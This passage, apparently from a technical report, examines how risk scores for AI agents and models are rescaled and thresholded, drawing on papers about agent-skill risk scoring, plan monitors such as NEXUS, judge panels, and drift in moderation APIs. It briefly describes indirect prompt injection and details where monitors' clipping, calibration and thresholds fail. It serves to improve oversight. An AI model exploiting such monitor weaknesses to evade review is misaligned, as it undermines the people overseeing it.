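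The scores can also stay the same when every agent improves. If all five agents' losses fell to a tenth of their original values, the minimum and maximum would fall in the same proportion and every score would be unchanged. Mazziotta and Pareto call such comparisons "relative" because they show who is ahead but not whether anyone has improved.

Scaling from worst to best also removes the original zero. In Mazziotta and Pareto's data on 30 countries in 2014, Greece had the lowest employment rate, 51%, and Switzerland the highest, 79%. Greece therefore scores 0 for employment, though about half of its working-age people had jobs. If a country with a rate of 40% were added, Greece's score would rise to 0.28.

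*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten AI models on four data science competitions, with time limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes. The competitions use different metrics, so in each setting (a combination of competition and time limit) the best model scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the others are scored by where their results fall between those two. Pinchuk notes that the scores are relative to the models tested but, unlike ranks, preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between models within each setting.

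When scores are scaled between the best and worst results, chance variation in the worst model's result changes the scores of the models in between. In a competition to forecast visitor numbers, the best model had a median error of 0.065 over five 20-minute runs. GLM 4.7 Flash had a median of 0.108, and the middle half of its results ranged from 0.070 to 0.222. Suppose it was the worst of the ten models. A rival with an error of 0.068 would then score 0.94. If GLM 4.7 Flash had instead had an error of 0.070 and still come last, the same rival would score about 0.47.

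In another competition, the best error was 0.05619, and many models had errors within a few ten-thousandths of it. If no model had a much larger error, the formula stretched differences of that size over the whole range from 0 to 1.

Pinchuk's main leaderboard takes each model's best score across the three time limits. In a competition to predict which bank customers would leave, MiniMax-M2.1 led at 4 minutes with 0.9267 on the competition's metric, and GPT OSS 120B led at 20 minutes with 0.9280. Both get a 1 because each led at one of the time limits. The difference between their results is tiny, but both would get a 1 however large it was.

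### Clipping at quantiles

A quantile is a value that a given share of the data falls below, so 95% of cases are below the 95% quantile. Using quantiles as goalposts (the values scored as 0 and 1) prevents one extreme result from setting the scale for all the others. Some values will always lie beyond the goalposts, so the method needs to clip them to 0 or 1.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *STARS*, use it to judge how risky it is for an AI agent to run an add-on skill. They compute one score for what the skill could do in general and another for how dangerous this particular use looks, given the user's request and what has happened so far. They convert both in the same way:

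$$s = \frac{x - q_{\text{low}}}{q_{\text{high}} - q_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $q_{\text{low}}$ and $q_{\text{high}}$ are a low and a high quantile of the scores in a separate validation set. Values below 0 then become 0, and values above 1 become 1. The final risk score is a weighted average of the two results.

Xie and colleagues give two options for putting an agent's actions, stated reasoning and messages on a common scale, and one uses nearly the same formula. It sets the ends of the scale at the 5% and 95% quantiles of a calibration set, which they keep separate from the test set. This improves on setting the ends from the tested sample, because adding a model to the test no longer changes the other models' scores, though all the scores now depend on the calibration set.

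For the five agents, suppose an earlier trial gave quantiles of \$200 and \$2,200. B and C are now well apart, at 0.1 and 0.4. But D and E are tied, so the scores don't show that one mistake cost 25 times as much as the other.

The choice of calibration data matters most when a new kind of attack appears. Zhang and colleagues took their quantiles from 500 validation records, none of which contained an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. They then tested the system on 450 records, all of them indirect prompt injections. The correct response was to block the skill in 17% of the validation records and 36% of the new ones. Any new attack that scored above the upper quantile got a 1, however far above it was.

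The combined score still ranked the dangerous cases better than the score for the particular use did alone, with 0.439 against 0.405 on a measure where a perfect ranking gets 1. But it was less well calibrated, meaning that its values were further from the risks they were supposed to express. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, because the combined score also contains information about the skill.

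### Logarithms and logistic squashing

A logarithmic conversion uses the same formula as fixed goalposts, but takes the logarithm of everything first:

$$s = \frac{\log x - \log L}{\log U - \log L}$$

With goalposts of \$1 and \$1,000,000, every tenfold increase in the loss adds one sixth to the score. All five agents get distinct, readable scores, and E is not clipped.

On a logarithmic scale, equal steps no longer stand for equal amounts of money. Going from \$100 to \$1,000 adds as much to the score as going from \$100,000 to \$1,000,000. This is harmless as long as people convert scores back to dollars before they do arithmetic. If they average the scores instead, they get 0.54, which corresponds to a loss of about \$1,740, while the average loss was \$21,100. Agents that lose nothing can't be scored directly, because zero has no logarithm. The usual remedies are to add a small amount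 to every value or to clip values at the lower goalpost.

Logistic squashing fits an unlimited range between 0 and 1 by means of an S-shaped curve. It is the other option that Xie and colleagues offer, and they recommend it for scores without natural bounds:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{\text{MAD}} \qquad\qquad s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the values' distances from their median. For the five agents, the median is \$1,000 and the MAD is \$900. If E had lost \$1 million instead of \$100,000, neither would change, so the other four agents' scores would stay the same.

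In practice, squashing also clips large values, though it has no explicit goalpost. The curve is strictly increasing, so it loses nothing mathematically, but computers store and print scores with limited precision. E is 110 MADs above the median, and its score is only about $10^{-48}$ below 1, so ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. With these numbers, the same happens to any loss above about \$34,000. If the score is printed with two decimals, every loss above about \$5,800 appears as 1.00.

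Using the median also means that the middle agent of the five always scores 0.5, whatever the agents do. If the company replaced them with five much safer agents and recomputed the median, the new middle agent would also score 0.5.

### Percentile ranks

The percentile ranks in the table give the share of a reference set at or below each value. The reference set is the five agents, so the scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The \$300 gap between A and B and the \$96,000 gap between D and E both become 0.2.

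Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use percentiles to decide when to trust a panel of judge models. The panel chooses between two answers by majority vote. For each vote, they measure how undecided the panel is, how uncertain the judges are or how far they depart from what the rest of the panel would predict, and how much the verdicts shift when the answers swap places or the instructions change. These signals have no common unit, so each becomes a percentile $z$ of a reference set that stays frozen afterwards. The combined risk score is

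$$1 - \left[(1 - z_U)(1 - z_C)(1 - z_S)\right]^{1/3}$$

Freezing the reference set keeps a vote's score from depending on which other votes are being evaluated. But a percentile can only take as many steps as there are items in the set. The largest reference set has 8,425 items. The smallest has 60, so its percentiles move in steps of about 0.017. All values that fall between two neighbouring reference items get the same score.

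The scale is even cruder at the top. A vote that matches or exceeds everything in the reference set on even one signal gets a percentile of 1 for that signal. One of the factors in the formula is then 0, so the total score is 1, even if all the other signals are reassuring and the vote barely exceeds the reference set's maximum.

The method works well for deciding which votes to accept and which to send to a human. On questions from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the panel's majority was wrong 34% of the time. Among the half of the votes with the lowest risk scores, it was wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 22% for the best competing method. Deciding which votes to accept only requires their order by risk, which percentiles mostly keep, so Ba and colleagues describe the result as a relative risk score. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the panel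 has an 80% chance of being wrong.

### Fixed numbers for categories

The last row of the table sorts losses into low (under \$500), medium (\$500 to \$5,000) and high (over \$5,000), scored as 0, 0.5 and 1. Banding gives A the same score as B, and C the same score as D. The even spacing of the scores is an assumption, as it is for severity ratings.

Zhang and colleagues assign numbers in this way to create the targets that their risk score should match. They convert each record's correct decision from "allow", "escalate" or "block" to 0, 0.5 or 1. This number makes up 65% of the target. The other 35% is a second score, which they calculate from such things as the type of attack and the skill's permissions. It restores some distinctions within each category. They say they built the target this way because independent judgements on a continuous scale were not yet available. The 0.5 for "escalate"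 is therefore a placeholder, and no evidence shows that escalating is halfway between allowing and blocking.

A judge model can also produce a score from 0 to 1 directly. Xie and colleagues have one rate a player's stated reasoning on qualities such as the intent to deceive, telling it that 0 means no support in the text, 0.5 means weak or ambiguous support, and 1 means explicit support. These are three ordered categories, so the meaning of a 0.7 depends on the judge model.

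### Blackwell's result

Whether a lossy conversion matters depends on the decision. Suppose the company expects each agent to repeat its costliest mistake next month, and can either keep an agent or suspend it at a fixed cost. The manager knows the list of five losses but sees only each agent's score, so he or she has to treat agents with the same score alike. The table shows the lowest total cost the manager can achieve.

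| Cost of suspending one agent | Manager sees dollars | Manager sees quantile-clipped scores | Manager sees three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$2,000 | \$5,500 | \$5,500 | \$6,500 |
| \$10,000 | \$15,500 | \$21,500 | \$15,500 |

When suspension costs \$10,000, only E is worth suspending. Clipping has made D and E indistinguishable, so the manager suspends both and wastes \$6,000. When suspension costs \$2,000, both are worth suspending and clipping does no harm. The categories set E apart, so they do no harm when suspension costs \$10,000. But they force the manager to treat C and D alike, which loses \$1,000 when suspension costs \$2,000.

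Neither kind of score ever beats the dollars, and this holds for every possible decision. The statistician David Blackwell studied the general case in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). Let $\theta$ be the true state of the world, $x$ the raw measurement and $s$ the score. The score is a "garbling" of the measurement if

$$P(s \mid \theta) = \sum_x g(s \mid x)\, P(x \mid \theta)$$

where $g$, the rule that turns measurements into scores, doesn't depend on $\theta$ in any other way. Clipping, rounding and banding all fit this description, and so does adding random noise. Blackwell's theorem is that a decision maker with the original signal can do at least as well as one with the garbled signal, whatever the options and the stakes.

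*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains why a raw measurement is always at least as useful as the score computed from it. Anyone who has the measurement can compute the score and then follow whatever rule they would have used with the score alone. If the conversion can be undone, the same argument applies in reverse, so the two are equally useful.

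The converse is also true but much harder to prove. If one signal is at least as good as another for every decision, the other must be a garbling of it. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for cases with two possible states. Later proofs by others covered only finitely many outcomes, and his *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction. It follows that in many pairs of signals, neither is at least as good as the other for every decision. The clipped scores and the categories are such a pair, since nobody can compute either from the other, and which is better depends on how much harm a suspension does.

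The theorem assumes that people use information perfectly and without effort, but a tired reviewer may well do worse with a thousand figures in dollars than with three colours.

It also covers only what happens after the measurement. Rauh and colleagues show that blurring the thing being measured can help. Their example has three states, and one action pays off in state 1 and another in state 2. A detector reads 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 2, but in state 1 it reads 1 two times out of three, which makes states 1 and 2 hard to tell apart. If the state is 0 or 1 and a random choice between the two replaces it before the reading, state 1 produces a reading of 1 only one time in three. The average payoff rises from 3/8 to 1/2. So a judge model could give more useful grades to a simplified incident report than to the full one, but simplifying the grades afterwards can't make them more informative.

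### Rare and very large harms

Clipping stops an extreme value from flattening all the other scores. This is useful in benchmarks, where an extreme value is often a crashed run or a typing error. When the raw measure is harm, though, the extreme value may be the most important one in the data.

Clipping at the 95% quantile gives the worst 5% of calibration cases the same score. A disaster that happens once in a thousand cases will normally be among them, so its score will almost certainly not show how bad it was. The calibration set may contain no such disaster, and then the upper goalpost is based only on ordinary mishaps.

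Averaging makes this worse. Suppose two more agents, F and G, make a thousand mistakes each. F's mistakes cost \$100 each, except for one that costs \$10 million, while G's all cost \$1,000. In total, F costs the company about \$10.1 million and G costs it \$1 million. With goalposts at \$0 and \$10,000 and clipping, F's average score is 0.011 and G's is 0.1, so G appears to be about nine times as dangerous as F even though it did about a tenth of the damage.

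## Which thresholds survive a change of scale

When an overseer changes the scale of a score, a threshold survives if it still picks out the same cases. Some thresholds survive any strictly increasing map, such as a logarithm, while others survive only a change of unit or zero point, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

### Thresholds on single quantities

Let $h$ be a strictly increasing map from a raw measure to a score. For any raw value $x$ and threshold $t$,

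$$x \ge t \iff h(x) \ge h(t)$$

because $h$ never gives a smaller value the same score as a larger one, or a higher score. A company that reviews every agent whose costliest mistake reached \$1,000 can therefore apply its threshold to the dollars or to their logarithms, provided that it converts the threshold too. With goalposts at \$1 and \$1,000,000, the threshold becomes 0.5. Both versions pick out C, D and E from the five purchasing agents.

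Rules that join several thresholds with "and" or "or" survive for the same reason. Suppose an overseer steps in if a system's violation rate is at least 0.01 and its task length is at least 8 hours, or if any reply reaches severity 4. Conversion doesn't change which systems meet each condition, so it doesn't change which systems trigger the rule. Each quantity can even have its own conversion, because the rule doesn't trade one quantity off against another. A threshold on a weighted sum may not survive, because the sum does make such trade-offs.

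Clipping is not strictly increasing, because it gives every value beyond a goalpost the same score. With goalposts at \$0 and \$10,000, a threshold of \$4,000 becomes 0.4 and works as before, but no score can represent a threshold of \$50,000. Losses of \$10,000 and \$100,000 both score 1, so the company must act on both or on neither. Under clipping, rounding or banding, a threshold survives if no value below it gets the same score as a value at or above it.

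### Quantiles and review budgets

Many teams don't know which score is dangerous, but they know how many cases their staff can review. If they review the 50 highest-scoring cases each day, applying a strictly increasing map to the scores doesn't change which 50 they review, unless ties at the cutoff are broken differently.

A budget of this kind is equivalent to a quantile threshold. *Learn then Bet* (2026), a paper on rules for intervening in an AI agent's work, proves this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For example, among 1,000 scores, the 51st highest is at most $p$ exactly when no more than 50 scores exceed $p$. Applying a strictly increasing map to both the scores and $p$ doesn't change that count.

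*An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) describes a result, published by Chambers in 2009, that characterises quantiles by a property called ordinal covariance. A summary has this property if converting the data and then summarising it gives the same answer as summarising the data and then converting the result. Subject to some technical conditions, any summary that has this property for all continuous, strictly increasing conversions is a quantile. The mean is not a quantile, so it lacks the property for some of these conversions.

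*Quantiles Equivariance* (2010) shows that, contrary to the usual textbook claim, a quantile such as the median may not convert to the same quantile of the converted values if the conversion has jumps. Suppose losses are spread evenly between \$0 and \$1,000, and a conversion adds a \$100 penalty to every loss of \$500 or more. The median loss, \$500, converts to \$600, but the median of the converted losses is \$500 under the traditional definition. The difference is harmless in practice because both numbers separate the same losses.

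Interpolating a threshold between observed values can do more damage, because the result depends on the scale. If the median falls between reference cases of \$100 and \$10,000, many programs report the midpoint, \$5,050. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint corresponds to \$1,000. A new loss of \$3,000 is below the first threshold but above the second. Using one of the observed values as the threshold avoids the problem.

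Whatever the scale, a team with a fixed budget of 50 reviews a day will review 50 cases when nothing is wrong and still only 50 when there are 500 attacks. The team could instead take a quantile of last month's scores as a fixed threshold and flag everything above it, but then somebody has to convert the threshold whenever the scale changes.

A score that works well for a review queue may be a poor basis for automatic blocking. Zhang and colleagues tuned their risk score for agent skills mainly by how well it ranked dangerous cases, including how many it placed in the top 10%. They found that settings which put most weight on the particular request often caught more dangerous cases within a fixed budget, but could also make fixed thresholds less reliable on familiar data.

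### ROC curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for every possible threshold on a score, the share of harmful cases that the threshold catches against the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. As *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) explains, the AUC is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for a score unrelated to the outcome.

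*Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) proves that the curve survives by converting the threshold back. If $S$ is the original score and $r$ a threshold on the converted score, then

$$P(h(S) > r \mid \text{harmless}) = P(S > h^{-1}(r) \mid \text{harmless})$$

and the same holds for harmful cases. Every point on the new curve is therefore a point on the old one. The proof extends to precision-recall curves, which plot the share of flagged cases that are harmful (precision) against the share of harmful cases that are flagged (recall).

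Rescaling can't fix a score that ranks cases badly. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on drawing conclusions from imperfect substitutes for a measurement, recommends replacing such a score, for example by retraining the model or giving it new inputs.

Conversions that create ties can change the AUC, and *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) notes that they can improve it. Suppose two harmless cases score 0.2 and 0.6, and two harmful ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The harmful case scores higher in three of the four pairs that match a harmful case with a harmless one, so the AUC is 0.75. If a conversion gives 0.5 and 0.6 the same score, the one wrongly ordered pair becomes a tie. A tie usually counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so the AUC rises to 0.875, although the new scores contain less information.

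Measures that don't depend on the scale can't justify a particular threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category of harm, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These figures would be the same if OpenAI squared every score. They help a developer judge how well the model separates harmful from harmless text, but not whether to block at 0.5 or 0.9.

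### Averages and expected harm

Changing the unit or the zero point doesn't affect whether an average exceeds a threshold, which is why averages suit interval scales, but taking logarithms can. The five purchasing agents' average loss of \$21,100 exceeds a threshold of \$10,000. On the logarithmic scale from \$1 to \$1,000,000, their average score of 0.54 is below the converted threshold of 0.667.

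Expected harm is an average weighted by probability, so it has the same weakness, and the consequences can be much worse. Suppose system P is certain to cause a loss of \$1,000. System Q has a 1% chance of causing a loss of \$1 million and otherwise causes a loss of \$1. An overseer scores losses on a logarithmic scale from 0 for \$1 to 1 for \$1 billion, so the score is $\log_{10}(\text{loss})/9$.

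| Measure | System P | System Q | Which looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | \$1,000 | 0.01 × \$1,000,000 + 0.99 × \$1 ≈ \$10,000 | Q |
| Expected score | 3/9 ≈ 0.333 | 0.01 × 6/9 + 0.99 × 0 ≈ 0.007 | P |
| 99.5th percentile of the loss | \$1,000 | \$1,000,000 | Q |
| 99.5th percentile of the score | 0.333 | 0.667 | Q |

Q is ten times as bad as P in dollars, but any threshold on the expected score that stops Q also stops P, because P is fifty times as bad as Q by that measure.

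Q has the same expected score as a certain loss of about \$1.15. An overseer minimising the expected score would therefore accept a 1% chance of losing \$1 million to avoid a certain loss of \$2. Most people who worry about disasters instead give large losses more weight than the amounts alone would suggest. Minimising the expected score would make sense if harm grew with the logarithm of the loss, but the convenience of the scale is not evidence that it does.

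The fix is again to do the arithmetic in dollars, if the dollar amounts are still available, and take the logarithm afterwards. P then scores 0.333 and Q scores 0.444, which puts them in the right order.

Q looks worse than P at the 99.5th percentile on both scales because Q's chance of disaster is more than 0.5%. But percentiles are stable only because they leave out much of the information about outcomes. Q's 98th percentile is \$1, so P looks worse at that percentile, again on both scales. If the chance of disaster were 0.4%, the 99.5th percentile wouldn't reflect it either, even though the expected loss would still be about \$4,000.

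### Rates of change

Some rules respond to how fast a measure is rising. Suppose the longest task that one system can finish grows from 1 hour to 2 hours in a quarter, while another system's grows from 10 hours to 15. The second system improved more in hours (5 against 1), but the first improved more in logarithms, because it doubled while the second grew by half. A rule that reacts to a rise of 3 hours would flag only the second system, while a rule that reacts to a doubling, which is a fixed rise in the logarithm, would flag only the first. Neither rule can be converted into the other, because the same increase in hours is a different increase in logarithms at each starting point.

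A change of scale preserves whether a measure went up or down. A threshold on the size of the increase also survives if only the unit or zero point changes and the threshold is converted to match, as when 3 hours a quarter becomes 180 minutes a quarter. A threshold on percentage growth survives a change of unit but not of zero point, for the same reason that 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Anyone who sets limits based on trends in AI capabilities therefore has to defend the choice of scale as well as the limit.

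### Fixed numbers

The simplest mistake is to change the scale and keep the old threshold. A threshold of 0.5 means a loss of \$1,000 on the logarithmic scale from \$1 to \$1,000,000, but \$50,000 on a linear scale from \$0 to \$100,000. It flags agents C, D and E on the logarithmic scale and only E on the linear one.

A change of definition can also change whether a system passes a threshold, even if nobody converts the scores. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that "attack success rates" in tests of AI systems can measure different things, such as success on a single try or at least one success in many tries. If an attack works on 1% of independent tries, it will work at least once in 50 tries about 39% of the time. A system could pass a 10% limit under one definition and fail it under the other.

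### Calibration

A fixed threshold is easier to defend when the scale has a fixed meaning. A probability score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases that score 0.8 turn out to be harmful. Squaring the scores would keep the cases in the same order but break this match, because the same cases would score 0.64 and 80% of them would still be harmful.

With calibrated scores, an overseer can derive the threshold from the costs of mistakes. Let $M$ be the cost of allowing a harmful action and $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. For an action that is harmful with probability $p$, allowing it costs $pM$ on average and blocking it costs $(1-p)B$. Blocking is cheaper when

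$$p > \frac{B}{B + M}$$

If missing a harm is 19 times as bad as mistakenly blocking something harmless, the threshold for blocking is a 0.05 probability of harm. The common threshold of 0.5 is correct only if both mistakes are equally bad. This calculation is no use for an uncalibrated score, since nobody knows which score corresponds to a probability of 0.05.

A calibrated score can still be uninformative. If 2% of all actions are harmful, a classifier that gives every action a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. An overseer also needs scores that rank harmful actions above harmless ones, and the ROC curve measures how well they do this.

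### How NEXUS sets its thresholds

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that inspects an AI agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The monitor applies nine fixed rules to detect problems such as missing permissions and irreversible actions, and separately checks for things like passwords and sensitive files. It also uses a statistical model that takes nine features of the plan, including its length and cost, and estimates the probability that the plan is unsafe. The monitor then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it, or asks the agent to revise it.

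The model's raw estimates were overconfident in the middle of the range. To correct them, Hossain and colleagues used Platt scaling, which converts a raw score $s$ into

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit cases with known outcomes, in this case 60 plans. If $a$ is positive, the conversion is strictly increasing, so it improves the calibration without changing the ranking.

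On 128 test plans, Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 0.085 to 0.013. To calculate this error, one sorts the scores into bins (here 15), compares the average score in each bin with the actual share of unsafe plans, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps instead of a smooth curve, achieved 0.012. Hossain and colleagues preferred Platt scaling because isotonic regression is more likely to fit chance patterns in a sample of 60. They also call Platt scaling's error the lowest, although isotonic regression's is lower in their table. The difference of 0.001 means little, since the bins hold fewer than nine test plans on average.

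If a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, the monitor blocks it at a score of 0.75 or more and otherwise asks the user to confirm. If a plan breaks no rule, the monitor asks for confirmation at 0.70 or more. The origin of these two thresholds is unclear. Hossain and colleagues say that they came from a separate validation set, but also give 0.30 and 0.10 as the best thresholds on that set. On the test plans, the monitor responded correctly 66.7% of the time with the higher pair and 65.1% with the lower pair. The result would have looked the same if Hossain and colleagues had picked the thresholds by looking at the test data, so it can't confirm, as they say it does, that the test data did not influence their choice.

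The choice between the two pairs of thresholds made almost no difference to how well the monitor detected unsafe plans. Its F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.949 with the higher pair and 0.953 with the lower. The rules and the check for sensitive content catch most unsafe plans whatever the score is. The score mainly helps choose between blocking a plan and asking the user, and it correctly moved 35 of the 128 plans from confirmation to blocking. Because NEXUS relies mostly on separate tests joined by "or", a badly placed threshold does less damage than it would in a system that relied on the score alone.

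The calibration itself might not carry over to real use. Hossain and colleagues generated the plans from templates, and 103 of the 128 test plans were unsafe, or 80%. If the share of unsafe plans changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, but safe and unsafe plans otherwise look the same as before, a calibrated probability $p$ becomes $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

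If only 1% of plans were unsafe, a plan with a score of 0.70 would have about a 0.6% probability of being unsafe. It might still be worth asking the user to confirm such a plan, but a reader who sees a threshold of 0.70 would expect a much higher risk. This conversion is also strictly increasing, so the operator can correct the threshold. To ask for confirmation only when the true probability is 70% or more, the operator would need to set the threshold at about 0.999.

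New kinds of attack can't be handled this simply, because the unsafe cases themselves look different. Zhang and colleagues tested their two main scores on prompt injections, which were absent from their validation data, and even the better calibrated score had an expected calibration error of 0.289.

### OpenAI's warning to developers

OpenAI's documentation once said that its moderation scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities," according to a forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a model whose scores better reflect the probability of a violation, and said that scores would be much more consistent across future models.

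Even so, OpenAI warns in its current guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that customers' policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time." It advises developers to treat scores as signals rather than as automatic decisions to block. The warning is about future changes and doesn't show that thresholds have already drifted. In June 2026, OpenAI's documented model was still the one from September 2024.

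Developers can also use OpenAI's own yes-or-no flags. In the war film example, the frame's violence score of 0.86 triggers a flag, but its graphic violence score of 0.38 does not. When OpenAI changes the model, it can adjust the thresholds behind these flags. A developer who wrote "block at 0.4" has to notice the change and adjust the number.

### The Perspective API

The best evidence of drifting thresholds comes from the Perspective API, a free tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Forum operators and researchers applied fixed thresholds to its scores. *Discourse Google Perspective API*, the documentation of a plug-in for forum software, suggests warning users at 0.85 and flagging posts for moderators at 0.9, and notes that the effect of the flagging threshold depends on the model.

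Perspective's scores were hard to interpret from the start. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. Even if the scores had been perfectly calibrated on that dataset, a comment that scored 0.9 would have only about an 8% chance of being toxic on a site where 1% of comments are. The scale also differed between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. For some purposes, no threshold would have worked. When other researchers compared the scores with human ratings of incivility in congressional tweets, the F1 never exceeded 0.33.

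Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether language models produce toxic text. They rescored the same texts with the API in February 2023 and compared the results with the published scores, which dated from before September 2020. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). The average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

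A shift in the scale explains only part of this change. If the new scores had been a strictly increasing function of the old ones, prompts could have crossed the threshold in only one direction. About 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic, but 232 went the other way. The ranking must therefore have changed too, and no converted threshold could have reproduced the old labels exactly. Because nearly all the prompts that switched became non-toxic, a lower threshold might still have kept the number of toxic prompts from falling so far.

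The drift also affected comparisons between AI models. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, had added models over several months and scored each one's output with whatever version of the API was running at the time. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell only from 0.107 to 0.090, but many models were nearly tied, so the model moved from 35th place to 23rd (first place is the least toxic).

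Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers rescore a control set of texts whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the control scores have changed. An overseer can also use control texts to convert a threshold, by scoring them with the old and new versions of the scorer and choosing the new threshold that flags the same share. The two thresholds may still flag different cases.

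According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. After that, users won't be able to rescore texts with Perspective. But Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so users can still score those texts with a replacement, compare the results, and look for a matching threshold.

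### Results by type of threshold

The table assumes that the overseer converts the threshold along with the scores, except in the last row. "No" means that at least some conversions of that kind change which cases the threshold selects.

| Threshold | Survives a change of unit or zero? | Survives any strictly increasing map? | Survives clipping, rounding or banding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one quantity | Yes | Yes | Only if no value below it gets the same score as one at or above it, which rules out thresholds above the clipping point |
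| Separate thresholds joined by "and" or "or" | Yes | Yes | Only if each one does |
| Quantile or fixed review budget | Yes | Yes | Only without new ties at the boundary |
| ROC curve and AUC | Yes | Yes | No, and the AUC can rise or fall |
| On an average or expected harm | Yes | No | No |
| On the size of an increase | Yes | No | No |
| On percentage growth | Unit only | No | No |
| Fixed number such as 0.5, not converted | No | No | No |

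## Combining different quantities into one score

Suppose an overseer wants to rank two AI models by risk. Model A complies with 2% of harmful requests and can finish tasks that take a person 8 hours. Model B complies with 6% but can only finish 4-hour tasks. The overseer treats the ability to finish longer tasks as a risk, because a more capable model can do more damage. Neither model is worse on both measures, so the ranking depends on how the overseer combines the two numbers.

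With goalposts of 0 and 10% for compliance and 0 and 16 hours for task length, model A scores 0.2 and 0.5, and model B scores 0.6 and 0.25. The averages are 0.35 for A and 0.425 for B. Another overseer might end the task scale at 8 hours, the length of a working day. The averages would then be 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B, which reverses the order and puts both models above a threshold of 0.5 that neither reached before.

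The table shows which model looks riskier under three aggregation rules, with the scores of A and B in brackets. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product.

| Aggregation rule | Tasks from 0 to 16 hours | Tasks from 0 to 8 hours | Tasks from 3 to 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | B (0.35, 0.425) | A (0.60, 0.55) | B (0.29, 0.34) |
| Geometric mean | B (0.32, 0.39) | B (0.45, 0.55) | A (0.28, 0.21) |
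| Maximum | B (0.50, 0.60) | A (1.00, 0.60) | B (0.38, 0.60) |

### Weights as trade-off rates

Model B's compliance rate is 4 percentage points higher, and model A's task length is 4 hours longer. The average therefore rates B as riskier if a percentage point adds more to it than an hour does. With the 16-hour goalpost, a point adds 0.05 and an hour adds about 0.03, so a point counts as much as 1.6 hours. With the 8-hour goalpost, a point counts as much as only 0.8 hours. With a 10-hour goalpost, a point and an hour would count equally, and both models would score 0.5.

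In general, let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights and $R_1$ and $R_2$ the distances between the goalposts. One unit of the first quantity then counts for

$$\frac{w_1/R_1}{w_2/R_2}$$

units of the second. This is the trade-off rate. Both weights in the example were one half throughout, yet the rate halved when the goalpost moved. To say that compliance and task length "each get half the weight" is therefore uninformative unless one also gives the goalposts. An overseer who shortens the task scale to 8 hours can keep the old ranking by changing the weights to two thirds for compliance and one third for task length. Every score then rises by a third, so the threshold of 0.5 has to become 0.67.

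People often choose weights without thinking about goalposts. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* describes a British pollution index that divided each pollutant load by its value in a base year and took its weights from opinion polls. Someone who tells a pollster that one kind of pollution matters twice as much as another is probably not thinking of base-year loads, but the formula treats a rise of 1% of the base-year load in the first as equal to a rise of 2% in the second.

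Sometimes the trade-off rate can come from scientific evidence. Phosphorus and nitrogen both over-fertilise lakes and rivers, and Welsch cites an estimate that a tonne of phosphorus has ten times the effect of a tonne of nitrogen. One can then add the two with weights of 10 and 1, and convert the weights if the units change. An overseer who could estimate the expected damage from a percentage point of compliance and from an hour of task length could combine them in the same way. A utility function can also provide the rate. Without any such basis, the trade-off rate is an accidental result of the goalposts, the values chosen to count as 0 and 1.

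### Quantities with separate units

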